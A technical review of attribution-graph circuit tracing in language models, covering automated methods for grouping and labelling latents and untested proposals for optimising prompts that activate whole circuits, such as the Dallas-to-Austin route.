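A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers combine latents into supernodes, groups that they treat as playing one role. Which latents belong together depends on the prompt. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Their differences were irrelevant here because only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering the latents' decoder directions or their connections, but no method covered all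 the groupings they needed, so they grouped the latents by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin". In another route, latents for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" latents, which also promote "say Austin".

The graph therefore predicts the effect of suppressing one of these groups in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested these predictions by setting each group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas and "say Austin" latents but had little effect on "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

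These results fit two routes that meet at "say Austin" much better than they fit a single chain. The swap that made the model answer "Sacramento" supports the Texas step more directly. To find the California latents for that swap, the researchers had to write and trace a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

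However, some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the interventions hold activations at their altered values over a range of layers, and within that range the direct effects must match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because the method doesn't guarantee that these match the graph. In a broader test, the graph's estimate of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the first was ablated. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention and got much worse over many layers.

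### What an attribution graph leaves out

Freezing attention makes the formula possible, but it also removes part of the explanation. For example, a model completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects latents for "Sally" to latents that promote "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The simple attention-only models where researchers first studied this behaviour attend to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt". The Dallas graph also shows what information reaches the end of the sentence, but not how the model determined which words to attend to.

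Circuit graphs also leave out inactive latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents. This suppression is needed to explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the graph doesn't show it. The researchers found the connection by comparing his name with the invented name "Michael Batkin".

Error nodes can also dominate a graph. On a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's response back to its origin. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. Optimised gibberish would probably cause the same problem. A gibberish prompt may therefore activate the right latents and still give an unreadable graph, which is a better reason to want fluent prompts for circuits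 than any that applies to single latents.

Each graph also describes only one prompt, and different prompts can use different latents for what looks like the same step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

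### Grouping latents automatically

Fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Since late 2025, several projects have tried to automate this, and they differ mainly in the evidence they use to group latents.

The simplest evidence that latents belong together is that they have similar meanings. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) start with a pruned graph for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they give OpenAI's GPT-5 mini five top dataset examples and the tokens that the latent most promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini describes each latent, then uses the descriptions to sort the latents into named groups. It groups the 50 most influential latents first, then assigns the rest, and finally merges or removes groups. Annotating a small graph costs about 5 cents, and annotating one with nearly 600 latents costs about 60 cents.

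They tested the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. It produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant latents but the method missed them, and in the last, the graph didn't contain them. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

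The researchers also compared the method's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick out which of ten described latents belonged to the group. It succeeded 80.8% of the time when the method grouped only the top 50 latents, compared with 66.6% for the human groups and 22.1% for random ones. This test favours the automatic method, which sorted the latents using the same kind of descriptions, while people can use other evidence. In a second test, the language model had to recognise texts that activate a latent in the group, and the automatic and human groups did almost equally well (81.7% and 81.8%).

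Both tests measure whether a group has a clear theme, not whether its latents do the same job in the circuit. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the effects between latents, as well as each latent's layer and token position. On arithmetic prompts, the method's labels were too coarse to describe the known steps.

### Testing latents on related prompts

Dataset examples describe a latent in general, but explaining a circuit requires knowing what the latent does on a particular prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) introduced probe prompting, which tries to find this out by observing each latent on a few related texts. The method starts with the graph of one prompt. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas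 is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each latent a role based on where in the probes it is most active.

The rules labelled one layer-20 latent "say capital" because, in the probes, it was most active on the word just before "capital", whether that was "is", "the" or "as". Its activity in the Dallas prompt alone, where it was highest on "is", might suggest that it responds to that word. Other latents respond to a particular word, a family of related words, or a relationship such as containment. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

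For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of the graph's 1,182 latents into eight groups. Birardi and Paulo report two scores for these groups. Completeness is the share of the input to the nodes that comes from grouped latents, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through grouped latents. The automatic groups scored 0.83 on completeness and 0.53 on replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human annotation of the same prompt.

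Replacement is lower than completeness because omissions compound along a path. If the groups cover 80% of every node's input, completeness is 0.8, but only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the influence along a three-step path is covered at every step.

The higher scores don't show that the automatic groups are better, since the human annotation used only 21 latents and both scores tend to rise as more latents are included. When Birardi and Paulo used the groups to change the model's answer to Austin from the capitals of the 49 other states, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. For this purpose, the extra 437 latents made almost no difference. (Only the Austin side of the comparison used human groups, because nobody had annotated the graphs for the other states.)

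In the larger tests, the researchers also swapped states by suppressing the groups for one state in each pair and amplifying the groups for the other. This redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random latents from the same layers and 4.2% for the latents with the most influence in the graph. On three other kinds of question, the success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

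These controls make it very unlikely that the labels are arbitrary. But a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and some combinations included latents for the answer itself. If amplifying the Austin latents makes the model output "Austin", that confirms the label "Austin" but doesn't show whether Texas leads to Austin. Swapping only the state latents would test that connection better. The connections in the finished diagram come from the original graph, and the main score doesn't test them one by one.

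### Grouping by causes and effects

If supernodes are supposed to play one role in a circuit, it makes sense to group their members by what activates them and what they affect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do this for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method takes a set of prompts and the model's most likely next tokens for each. For every neuron that matters on a prompt, it computes two lists:

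$$\text{in}_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i},\qquad \text{out}_j=m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ in the prompt, and $y_j$ is the logit of a possible next token. The first list estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each possible next token. Like the attribution formula, both multiply a value by a slope computed with the model's nonlinear steps frozen.

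Two neurons count as similar only if both lists are similar. If $p$ is the cosine similarity of their input lists and $q$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, the score is

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. The researchers average the score over all the prompts on which both neurons matter, and then cluster the neurons. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer. At most 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods. The clusters aren't sharply separated, scoring 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means clear separation.

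A language model then describes each cluster's inputs and outputs, and a second model uses the description to predict the numbers in the lists. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. On eight hand-made groups for the Dallas prompt, descriptions of the inputs averaged 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for a human expert. Descriptions of the outputs averaged 0.81 for the model and 0.65 for the expert. The language model had an advantage because the researchers kept the highest-scoring of its 20 descriptions.

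On the Dallas question, Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a cluster that promotes the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas". Most other clusters had little effect when ablated alone.

ADAG comes closer to explaining connections than the two previous methods, because its descriptions cover what in the prompt activates a cluster and which answers the cluster promotes, but not what happens in between. ADAG also draws weighted edges from one cluster to another, but no language model describes these edges, and the description score doesn't depend on them.

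### Following the connections

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses connections to explain a single latent. Its method, CircuitLens, takes one transcoder latent and 100 corpus passages that activate it to different degrees. For each passage, it calculates which earlier tokens contributed to the activation and through which attention heads, then hides all the other tokens. It can also mark the words that the latent influenced in the text the model generated next.

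One latent in layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B is active when a text refers back to something it has already mentioned. A label based only on the word where the latent is active could easily miss this, because the activation also depends on the earlier mention. Tracing the contributions through attention shows both the word and the earlier mention.

CircuitLens also checks whether a latent has more than one cause. For each passage, it lists the latents and attention heads that contributed to the latent's activation. It then measures the similarity of two passages by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that appear in either list. If two passages have three contributors each and share two, their similarity is 2/4. CircuitLens clusters passages with similar contributors, and a language model describes each cluster and then combines the descriptions into one for the latent.

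The researchers score these descriptions with a framework called FADE, in which a language model judges how well a description matches the latent. The score therefore applies to the label and not to the connections used to produce it. CircuitLens explains the connections into and out of one latent, and someone would still have to combine many such explanations to describe a circuit. Also, the calculation takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows which earlier word mattered but not why the head attended to it. (Arora and colleagues cite more recent work that traces attention patterns as well.)

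*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to read a whole attribution graph automatically. It gives a group of language-model agents the graph and a question in plain English, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents follow connections through the graph over several steps, and can intervene on latents to test an idea. Their explanation can therefore cover connections as well as groups.

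Tan and colleagues tested the system on tasks that included detecting spurious features and finding out what a model had learned to hide. It matched or outperformed methods that were designed for each task and didn't use the graph. This is good evidence that the graphs contain useful information, but weaker evidence that the agents' account of the circuit is right, because an agent can reach the correct answer from the labels of a few latents without understanding how they affect each other.

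### Circuits across many prompts

One way to get beyond a single prompt is to look at the weights alone. The product $d_s\cdot w_t$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so in principle we could calculate it for every pair of latents to map all their direct connections within a token position. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that many of the strongest connections made no sense. With millions of latents sharing one residual stream, almost any two directions overlap a little. Two latents that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, but that connection has no effect on what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

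To filter it out, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,(d_s\cdot w_t)$$

The averages run over tokens in a corpus. If the two latents are never active together, the result is zero. After this correction, many more of the connections of a "say a game name" latent were interpretable.

However, the correction makes the map depend on the corpus. A tiny weight can rank highly because its latents are often active together, and a large weight can disappear from the map if its latents rarely are. The correction also hides inhibition, because a latent that reliably switches another off is seldom active at the same time.

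The global map worked best on addition, where the researchers could run the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of these sums, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promote latents for results ending in 5.

Running the complete set of sums also revealed wrong labels. Based on dataset examples, one of the "6 plus 9" latents had seemed to represent results ending in 5. That label describes a later step of the calculation, so using it would have put the result before the addition that produces it. Running every relevant prompt prevents such mistakes, but this is possible for few subjects.

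WeightLens, a second method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, also starts from the weights. To describe a latent, it finds tokens and earlier latents with unusually strong connections to that latent, and collects the tokens associated with them. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps those that activate the latent. The method needs no corpus. For latents that respond to particular words regardless of context, its descriptions were as good as or better than those of existing methods. Single tokens aren't enough to describe latents that depend on context.

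ADAG traces each prompt separately but uses the same clusters for all the prompts in the set, so one cluster can appear in the graphs for Dallas and for other cities. It can only average over the prompts it receives. If they are all about capitals, a cluster may combine neurons that would behave differently on another subject.

### Where the prompts come from

Apart from the methods that begin with weights, all of these depend on prompts that someone chose in advance or took from a corpus. Lindsey and colleagues wrote the Dallas prompt because they already suspected that the model might reason in two steps. Patel and colleagues searched more broadly by tracing 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. They had a language model rate how interesting the annotated graphs were, then read the top ten themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, the model they were tracing continued "the highway begins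 to follow the North" with "Fork", and latents for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When they let the model write more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river.

A search like this can only find circuits that the snippets activate. Birardi and Paulo see a similar limit in their probes, which are all simple variations on the original prompt. They suggest adding near misses, which differ from the original in one respect that the model might confuse, and letting an agent choose each new probe based on the results of the last.

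Prompt optimisation could extend the search beyond hand-written prompts and corpora. Suppose the weights show a strong connection between two latents that are never active together in the corpus. The connection could be interference, or it could be real but unused in the corpus. The correction for interference sets the connection to zero in either case. To tell which it is, a researcher needs a readable prompt on which the first latent is active and contributes substantially to activating the second. None of the methods above searches for such a prompt, and the joint scores used so far don't measure that contribution.

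## What objective would target a circuit?

Cardoso and colleagues left circuits to future work in February 2026, and nobody seems to have published an attempt since. Three searches of the main preprint archive for machine learning on 4 December 2026 found no paper that optimises a prompt for latents in several layers, for an edge between two latents, or for a longer path. Such a paper could exist elsewhere or under another name. The objectives for language models below are therefore untested proposals. Apart from results credited to a source, the arguments about them rest on published formulas and invented examples.

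### Optimising only the last latent

The simplest approach is to use ADAPT to find a prompt that strongly activates the last latent of the suspected circuit, such as "say Austin", and then trace an attribution graph on that prompt. This needs no new objective, both tools already exist, and the ADAPT run takes about 80 seconds. A circuit-level objective is worth developing only if it does better than this.

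The approach works if the latent has only one route, or if the route we care about produces the highest activation. But a model can also predict "Austin" because the word appeared earlier in the text, as with "Aunt Sally", and the score doesn't discourage this. The likely result is a prompt that repeats "Austin" several times. Its graph would connect latents for the word "Austin" directly to "say Austin", leaving out Texas. The graph could be accurate without helping us understand how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

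Copying can also be harder to spot. Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option (B). The graph attributed the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A prompt optimised for "say Austin" could likewise become a multiple-choice question with Austin as an option. Banning the word "Austin" would prevent plain repetition, but the search could still use a misspelling or a transliteration.

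There is some evidence that several routes can activate the same latent. Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped the passages that activate one layer-12 latent by the attention heads that contributed to the activation, and found patterns that the activations alone didn't reveal. An optimiser can also stray far from the usual route, as work on image classifiers shows. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), an unconstrained optimiser started from an all-black image and made the classifier predict the requested category for 92.8% to 100% of targets in convolutional networks and 99.5% in a small vision transformer.

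One remedy is to run the search many times, trace every result, and keep the prompts whose graphs contain the right route. If one run in ten finds that route, this takes about 13 minutes of optimisation on average, plus the time for tracing. If one run in a thousand does, the optimisation takes about 22 hours. Repeated search is therefore a serious alternative for common routes, and a better objective is mainly needed for rare ones.

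### Visualising one route at a time

Researchers have already separated routes in image models, by changing the network instead of the objective. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, worked mainly with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Its detectors are called filters, and a kernel is the connection from a filter in one layer to a filter in the next. They estimated how much each kernel contributed to a target filter's activation on a set of images, removed all but the most important ones, and did no further training. They then optimised images for the target as the pruned network computes it:

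$$x^*=\arg\max_x \hat f(x)$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the target's activation in the pruned network.

For one filter, pruning reduced 12,864 kernels to 13, and the filter's activations on 2,000 images stayed highly correlated with the originals. The ordinary visualisation of this filter looked complicated, but the pruned circuit suggested that the filter mostly detects a magenta dot slightly right of centre.

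Another filter responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once for each group of images, producing two subcircuits. Each preserved the filter's response to its own group at levels of pruning that degraded the response to the other. The subcircuits used much the same kernels in the first layer but diverged after that, and their visualisations were clearly different. As a control, the researchers mixed the two groups and split the images at random. The resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily and worked equally well on both halves, so the earlier separation wasn't just a result of splitting the images.

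This is close to what we want for "say Austin", which is a separate optimised input for each of the two routes to one target. The main limitation is that pruning required example images for each route. The terrier filter also came from a version of AlexNet trained to have sparse connections, which may make its routes easier to separate.

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, give a reason not to infer the circuit from the top filter's visualisation alone. They designed a fine-tuning attack to preserve that visualisation while lowering the ranking of the kernels that had seemed most important, and report that it could manipulate circuits in AlexNet and ResNet-50. So the same visualisation is evidently compatible with quite different circuit diagrams, although ordinary models have not been attacked in this way, and changing the ranking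 need not change the computation by the same amount.

In a language model, we could ablate the latents for the word "Austin" at every token and then run ADAPT on "say Austin". This would at least partly close the main copying route, so the search would have to find another. But the ablated model may behave strangely on unusual prompts, which are the kind an optimiser produces. We would therefore also need to check that the finished prompt activates "say Austin" in the unaltered model, and that its graph shows the intended route.

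### A soft minimum across layers

We can reward the intermediate steps instead of altering the model. The numbers in this table are invented. The first four columns show each latent's highest activation in the prompt as a fraction of its dataset maximum. The last column shows the share of the input to "say Austin" that comes from Texas.

| Hypothetical prompt | Dallas | Texas | "say Austin" | Word "Austin" | Texas's share |
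|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "Austin" | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Lists "Dallas, Texas, Austin, Austin" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 50% |

Optimising only the last latent selects the first prompt. To require all three steps, we can score the prompt by a soft minimum over the $k$ latents in the circuit:

$$S(s)=-\tau\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i(s)/\tau}\Big),\qquad r_i(s)=\frac{\max_j f_i(s,j)}{m_i}$$

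Here $f_i(s,j)$ is latent $i$'s activation at token $j$ of prompt $s$, and $m_i$ is that latent's maximum activation over the dataset. The score is close to the minimum when $\tau$ is small and close to the average when $\tau$ is large. Unlike a plain minimum, the score gives every latent some weight in the gradient, with the most on the weakest. With $\tau=0.1$, the three prompts score 0.08, 0.90 and 0.63.

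Each latent can be active at a different token, which suits circuits because they usually have to move information between parts of a sentence. The latents can come from any layer, since one forward pass computes all the activations.

But the soft minimum ranks the list first. "Dallas" activates the Dallas latent, "Texas" activates the Texas latent, and the repeated "Austin" activates "say Austin", while the latents barely affect one another. A fluency penalty wouldn't reliably help, because lists of places are normal text. Requiring each latent to be active no earlier than the one before it in the circuit wouldn't exclude the list either, because the list already meets that requirement.

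The objective also depends on choosing the right latents. As with the "during" prompts, different prompts may use different latents for the same step, so a search that targets one particular "say Austin" latent may miss some of these prompts. Replacing each latent's activation with the summed activation of its supernode would help, provided the supernode groups the right latents.

The soft minimum therefore can't establish a circuit, but it could be useful as a first stage that quickly finds prompts on which all the parts are active. A more selective objective could then be used to improve those prompts.

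### Scoring an edge or a path

If the aim is for one latent to activate another, it makes sense to reward the effect itself. For a source latent $a$ and a target latent $t$ at the same token, the attribution formula gives

$$A_{a\to t}=z_a\,(d_a\cdot w_t)$$

where $z_a$ is the source's activation and the weight in brackets is the same for every prompt. If the weight is positive, and we leave aside the rescaling between layers, maximising this edge is the same as maximising $z_a$. The "edge objective" then reduces to ordinary feature visualisation of the source, and the best prompt may not activate the target at all.

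Dividing by everything else that reaches the target solves part of the problem:

$$\rho_{a\to t}=\frac{A_{a\to t}}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|}$$

The sum runs over all the inputs to $t$, including the error nodes. The last column of the table gives this share. Including the error nodes also usefully penalises prompts that the transcoder describes badly, because a large error contribution lowers every other input's share.

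The share can be high even when the target is barely active. We could therefore score a prompt by the smaller of $\rho_{a\to t}$ and $r_t$, the target's scaled activation. The three prompts in the table then score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.50, and the question about Dallas now ranks first.

When the target needs several inputs, rewarding only one edge can give the search an incentive to remove the others. In the earlier example, "say Austin" receives 3 from Texas, 2 from "say a capital" and −1 from everything else, so Texas's share is 3/6, or 50%. Removing "say a capital", which the circuit needs, raises that share to 3/4, or 75%, so the search is rewarded for removing it, at least until the target's activation becomes the lower of the two numbers. A better score would add up the shares of all the edges in the proposed circuit, which gives 5/6, or 83%, with both inputs present and 75% with Texas alone.

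For a path with $m$ edges, we can multiply the shares and take the $m$-th root:

$$P=\left(\rho_1\,\rho_2\cdots\rho_m\right)^{1/m}$$

Without the root, a path of five edges with a 50% share each would score only 3%, and a short path would beat a long one just because it has fewer edges. If any share is zero or negative, the path should score zero. A search that starts at zero has no gradient to follow, so it would have to begin with prompts found by the soft minimum.

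The path score also depends on how the transcoder divides the computation. The chain of Copenhagen latents on the Zagreb prompt appears only with ordinary transcoders, so targeting the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder would need a different path objective. The edges also only estimate effects in the original model, so an optimiser could find a prompt that scores well because of errors in those estimates.

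### Why attention makes edges harder to optimise

Most interesting edges run between different tokens, which means that they pass through attention. For a route through one attention head, the attribution formula is

$$A_{a\to t}=z_a\,\alpha\,c,\qquad c=w_t\cdot O\,d_a$$

Leaving aside the rescaling again, $c$ is the same for every prompt. The source's activation $z_a$ and the attention weight $\alpha$ both change, so the gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings has two terms:

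$$\nabla A_{a\to t}=c\left(\alpha\,\nabla z_a+z_a\,\nabla\alpha\right)$$

Circuit tracing treats $\alpha$ as a constant, which is fine for explaining a single prompt. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model, the edge weights depend on attention probabilities and normalisation factors stored from one forward pass, so they are constant only for that pass. An optimiser changes the prompt at every step, so the weights change too. If we reuse the frozen calculation to get the gradient, the second term disappears. The gradient then helps to find tokens that activate the source, but not tokens that make the later position attend to it.

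Unfreezing the attention brings back the second term, but it can be extremely small. The model computes a score $q$ for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, whose slope is

$$\frac{\partial\alpha}{\partial q}=\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ the slope is 0.25, and at $\alpha=0.001$ it is about 0.001. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes when the token receives hardly any attention, which is when it would be most useful to the search. Optimising the logarithm of the edge helps, because the slope of $\log\alpha$ is $1-\alpha$, which is 0.999 at $\alpha=0.001$. This only works for positive edges, and a head can have a negative $c$, so the sum over several heads needs more care.

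The score $q$ is also complicated. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as a quadratic form over the residual stream, so it depends on pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token that receives attention. With a hundred active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs per head. A prompt optimised for the edge would give an example of the head attending to the source, but explaining why it does so would take further work.

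If the edge combines many routes through several heads, we need a backward pass just to compute its value. To get the gradient of that value, we then have to differentiate through the backward pass, which takes more memory and time.

GCG and ADAPT use gradients only to suggest token swaps. We could take suggestions from the gradient of the soft minimum, or from ADAPT's logit-swaps, which need no gradient, and then score each candidate by its actual edge. For a route through a single head, the forward pass already provides $z_a$ and $\alpha$, and we can compute $c$ once in advance. Summing over all routes would need a backward pass for each candidate. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, scoring would take three times as long, and an 80-second run would take up to four minutes. The differentiation problem therefore makes the search slower but still practical.

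### Rewarding some features and penalising others

Another way to select a route is to penalise the alternatives. With $N$ as the set of latents that we want to keep inactive, the score becomes

$$C(s)=S(s)-\mu\max_{k\in N}r_k(s)$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, $N$ would contain the latents for the word "Austin". With $\mu=1$, the three prompts score −0.92, 0.00 and 0.63, so the question comes first here too, without any need to compute an edge.

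It is hard to know what to penalise. A natural procedure is to optimise "say Austin" alone, trace the graph, add the strongest unwanted inputs to $N$, and repeat. After a few rounds, the search might find the route through Texas. It might also work through a long series of near-copies, since a network often spreads one concept over many latents. Some of the information may also be in the transcoder's errors, which penalties on latents don't cover.

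Penalising a "word" latent can also exclude the circuit itself, if that latent also becomes active when the model has inferred the answer, before any "Austin" appears in the text. It would be more precise to penalise only the edge from the word latent at an earlier "Austin" to "say Austin", and allow the latent to be active elsewhere, but this brings back the problems with attention.

If the best prompt avoids every penalised route but activates "say Austin" only weakly, the route through Texas may be weak, or the search may have failed. Running the same search for "say Sacramento" and the equivalent features for other capitals would show whether the procedure ever works.

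The same formula can supply prompts for the four-cell test. Rewarding $a$ while penalising $b$ gives a prompt for the cell where only $a$ is active, and swapping them gives one for the cell where only $b$ is active. The two prompts will usually differ in many other ways, so a difference in the target's activation may not be due to $a$ or $b$.

### Optimising a pair of prompts

To control for everything else, we could optimise two prompts together and require them to be as similar as possible. Researchers already write such pairs by hand, for example with one prompt about Michael Jordan and another about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Ameisen and colleagues expect contrastive pairs to be important in many circuit analyses.

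Let prompts $s$ and $s'$ have the same number of tokens, and let $a$ be an SAE latent that is active only in $s$. One possible score is

$$D(s,s')=\left|r_t(s)-r_t(s')\right|-\mu\,u,\qquad u=\frac{\lVert\Delta x-\Delta z_a\,d_a\rVert}{\lVert\Delta x\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the difference between the two residual streams at $a$'s layer, taken over all tokens, and $\Delta z_a\,d_a$ is the part of it that comes from $a$. If $u$ is zero, the prompts differ only in $a$ at that layer. Everything the model computes afterwards depends on the residual stream there, so any difference in a later latent $t$ must be an effect of $a$. Comparing the prompts would then be equivalent to an ablation, except that both prompts are real.

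Real text won't come close to this. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" changes the city, the state, the region and probably much else. If the change consists of 25 perpendicular components of equal size, one of which is $a$, the other 24 make up 96% of the squared length, and $u$ is about 0.98. A pair in which $a$ doesn't change at all has $u=1$, so the penalty hardly distinguishes a usable pair from a useless one. Counting how many other latents switch on or off might work better. Looking for pairs that differ in one supernode, such as the group of latents related to Texas, may also be more realistic than looking for pairs that differ in a single latent.

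Pairs can reveal inhibition, which is a clear advantage over the soft minimum. If $a$ suppresses $t$, the pair score can be high because $t$ is active in $s'$ and inactive in $s$, as the "can't answer" latents were for the two names. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive latents that would become active after ablating just one other latent. Those would be good targets for a pair search, which could look for a natural edit with the same effect.

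### Where the candidates come from

All of these objectives require us to choose the latents first, and trying every combination isn't feasible. At 80 seconds each, the 134 million pairs among the 16,384 latents of one SAE would take about 340 GPU-years, and those latents are all in the same layer, so they can't affect each other. Gemma 2 2B has about 87 billion pairs of latents from different layers, which would take about 220,000 GPU-years. Circuits with three or more latents would take far longer.

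Faster generation alone wouldn't fix this. If a model like the MAEM could handle a pair of latents in the 3.35 seconds it takes for one direction, the 134 million pairs in one layer would still need about 14 GPU-years, though on a faster type of GPU. Restricting the search to one subject would still leave a long search. Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 latents that are prominent on two-digit addition in their 18-layer model, which form 4.3 million pairs and would take about 11 GPU-years at 80 seconds each.

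Attribution graphs are the most reliable source of candidates. With the default pruning, the graph for one of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompts had 55 nodes. Even if all of them were latents, they would form only 1,485 pairs, which would take 33 hours. The graph already comes with a prompt on which the circuit is active, so optimisation would be useful for finding very different prompts that use the same connections, to see how general the circuit is.

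For circuits that no known prompt activates, the weights are a better source of latent pairs to target. If we take the ten strongest connections from each latent in one layer to latents in another, we get 163,840 pairs, which would take about 150 GPU-days to search. Many of these connections will be interference, but correcting for it with corpus statistics would also remove the rare combinations that are the reason to use optimisation. It would make more sense to rank pairs by raw weight, discard those that a corpus already covers, and optimise prompts for the strongest remaining pairs.

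*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) provides a list of possible pathways that is already partly readable. It restricts the features to one domain and builds two graphs, one from features that occur together in a corpus and one from the transcoder's links between layers. The second graph has a static version, which contains the possible pathways, and a dynamic version, which shows the pathways active in a given text. Pathways that are in the static graph but inactive in all the available texts would be good candidates for prompt optimisation. However, the static graph uses summary activation statistics, so it may already exclude the rarest connections.

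### Generators that take several directions

Once there are thousands of candidates, it may be worth training a model to write the prompts. The MAEM takes only one direction as input, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that it fails on some latents because one direction doesn't sufficiently determine the context in which the feature is active. If they are right, other models that interpret a feature from a single direction should also do poorly on those latents.

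Their results fit the conjecture but don't establish it. Even with 64 texts per latent, the MAEM failed to activate 6.5% of the latents at all. It failed on 29% of latents related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of latents for topics. This difference is plausible if the direction captures something like "a new item starts here" but little about the kind of list. A language model given corpus passages as examples could activate the latents on which the MAEM failed, so models can write suitable texts. But the MAEM also failed more often on rare latents, so it may simply have had too little relevant training.

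A circuit supplies additional directions. Given only "say Austin", a generator could produce any text that leads to "Austin". Adding the Dallas and Texas features gives it much more information about the intended context. A new version of the MAEM could have one placeholder token for each latent, along with a label for that latent's layer.

Two of the MAEM's results suggest that this is worth trying. One comes from a test with 92 factual prompts that depend on an unstated intermediate step. For example, one prompt asks about the state flag with the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair", where the unstated step is "bear". The MAEM received the whole residual stream vector at the last token, which combines many features, and wrote eight texts per prompt. At least one of the eight named the missing step for 50% of the prompts, compared with 31.5% for corpus search. A method that describes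 the vector in words reached 81.5%, but with much longer outputs. So the MAEM can turn a combination of features into text that includes an intermediate step, at least when the combination comes from a real prompt.

The other result suggests that a generator doesn't always need separate training for each layer. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small changes into the model so that a trigger word made it produce certain related words, then gave the MAEM the resulting change in the residual stream at the trigger. The MAEM had trained only on layer 42, but 73% of its texts named the related words when the vectors came from layer 50, and the same share did for layer 62. These targets were easy in one sense, since each vector represented a single trained association.

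Reinforcement learning would also avoid the differentiation problem, because it requires only a number for each finished text and no gradient through the attention weights. The reward could be the soft minimum, an edge's share or the path score. It should include an edge or a penalty, because with the soft minimum alone the generator would probably learn to write lists of place names.

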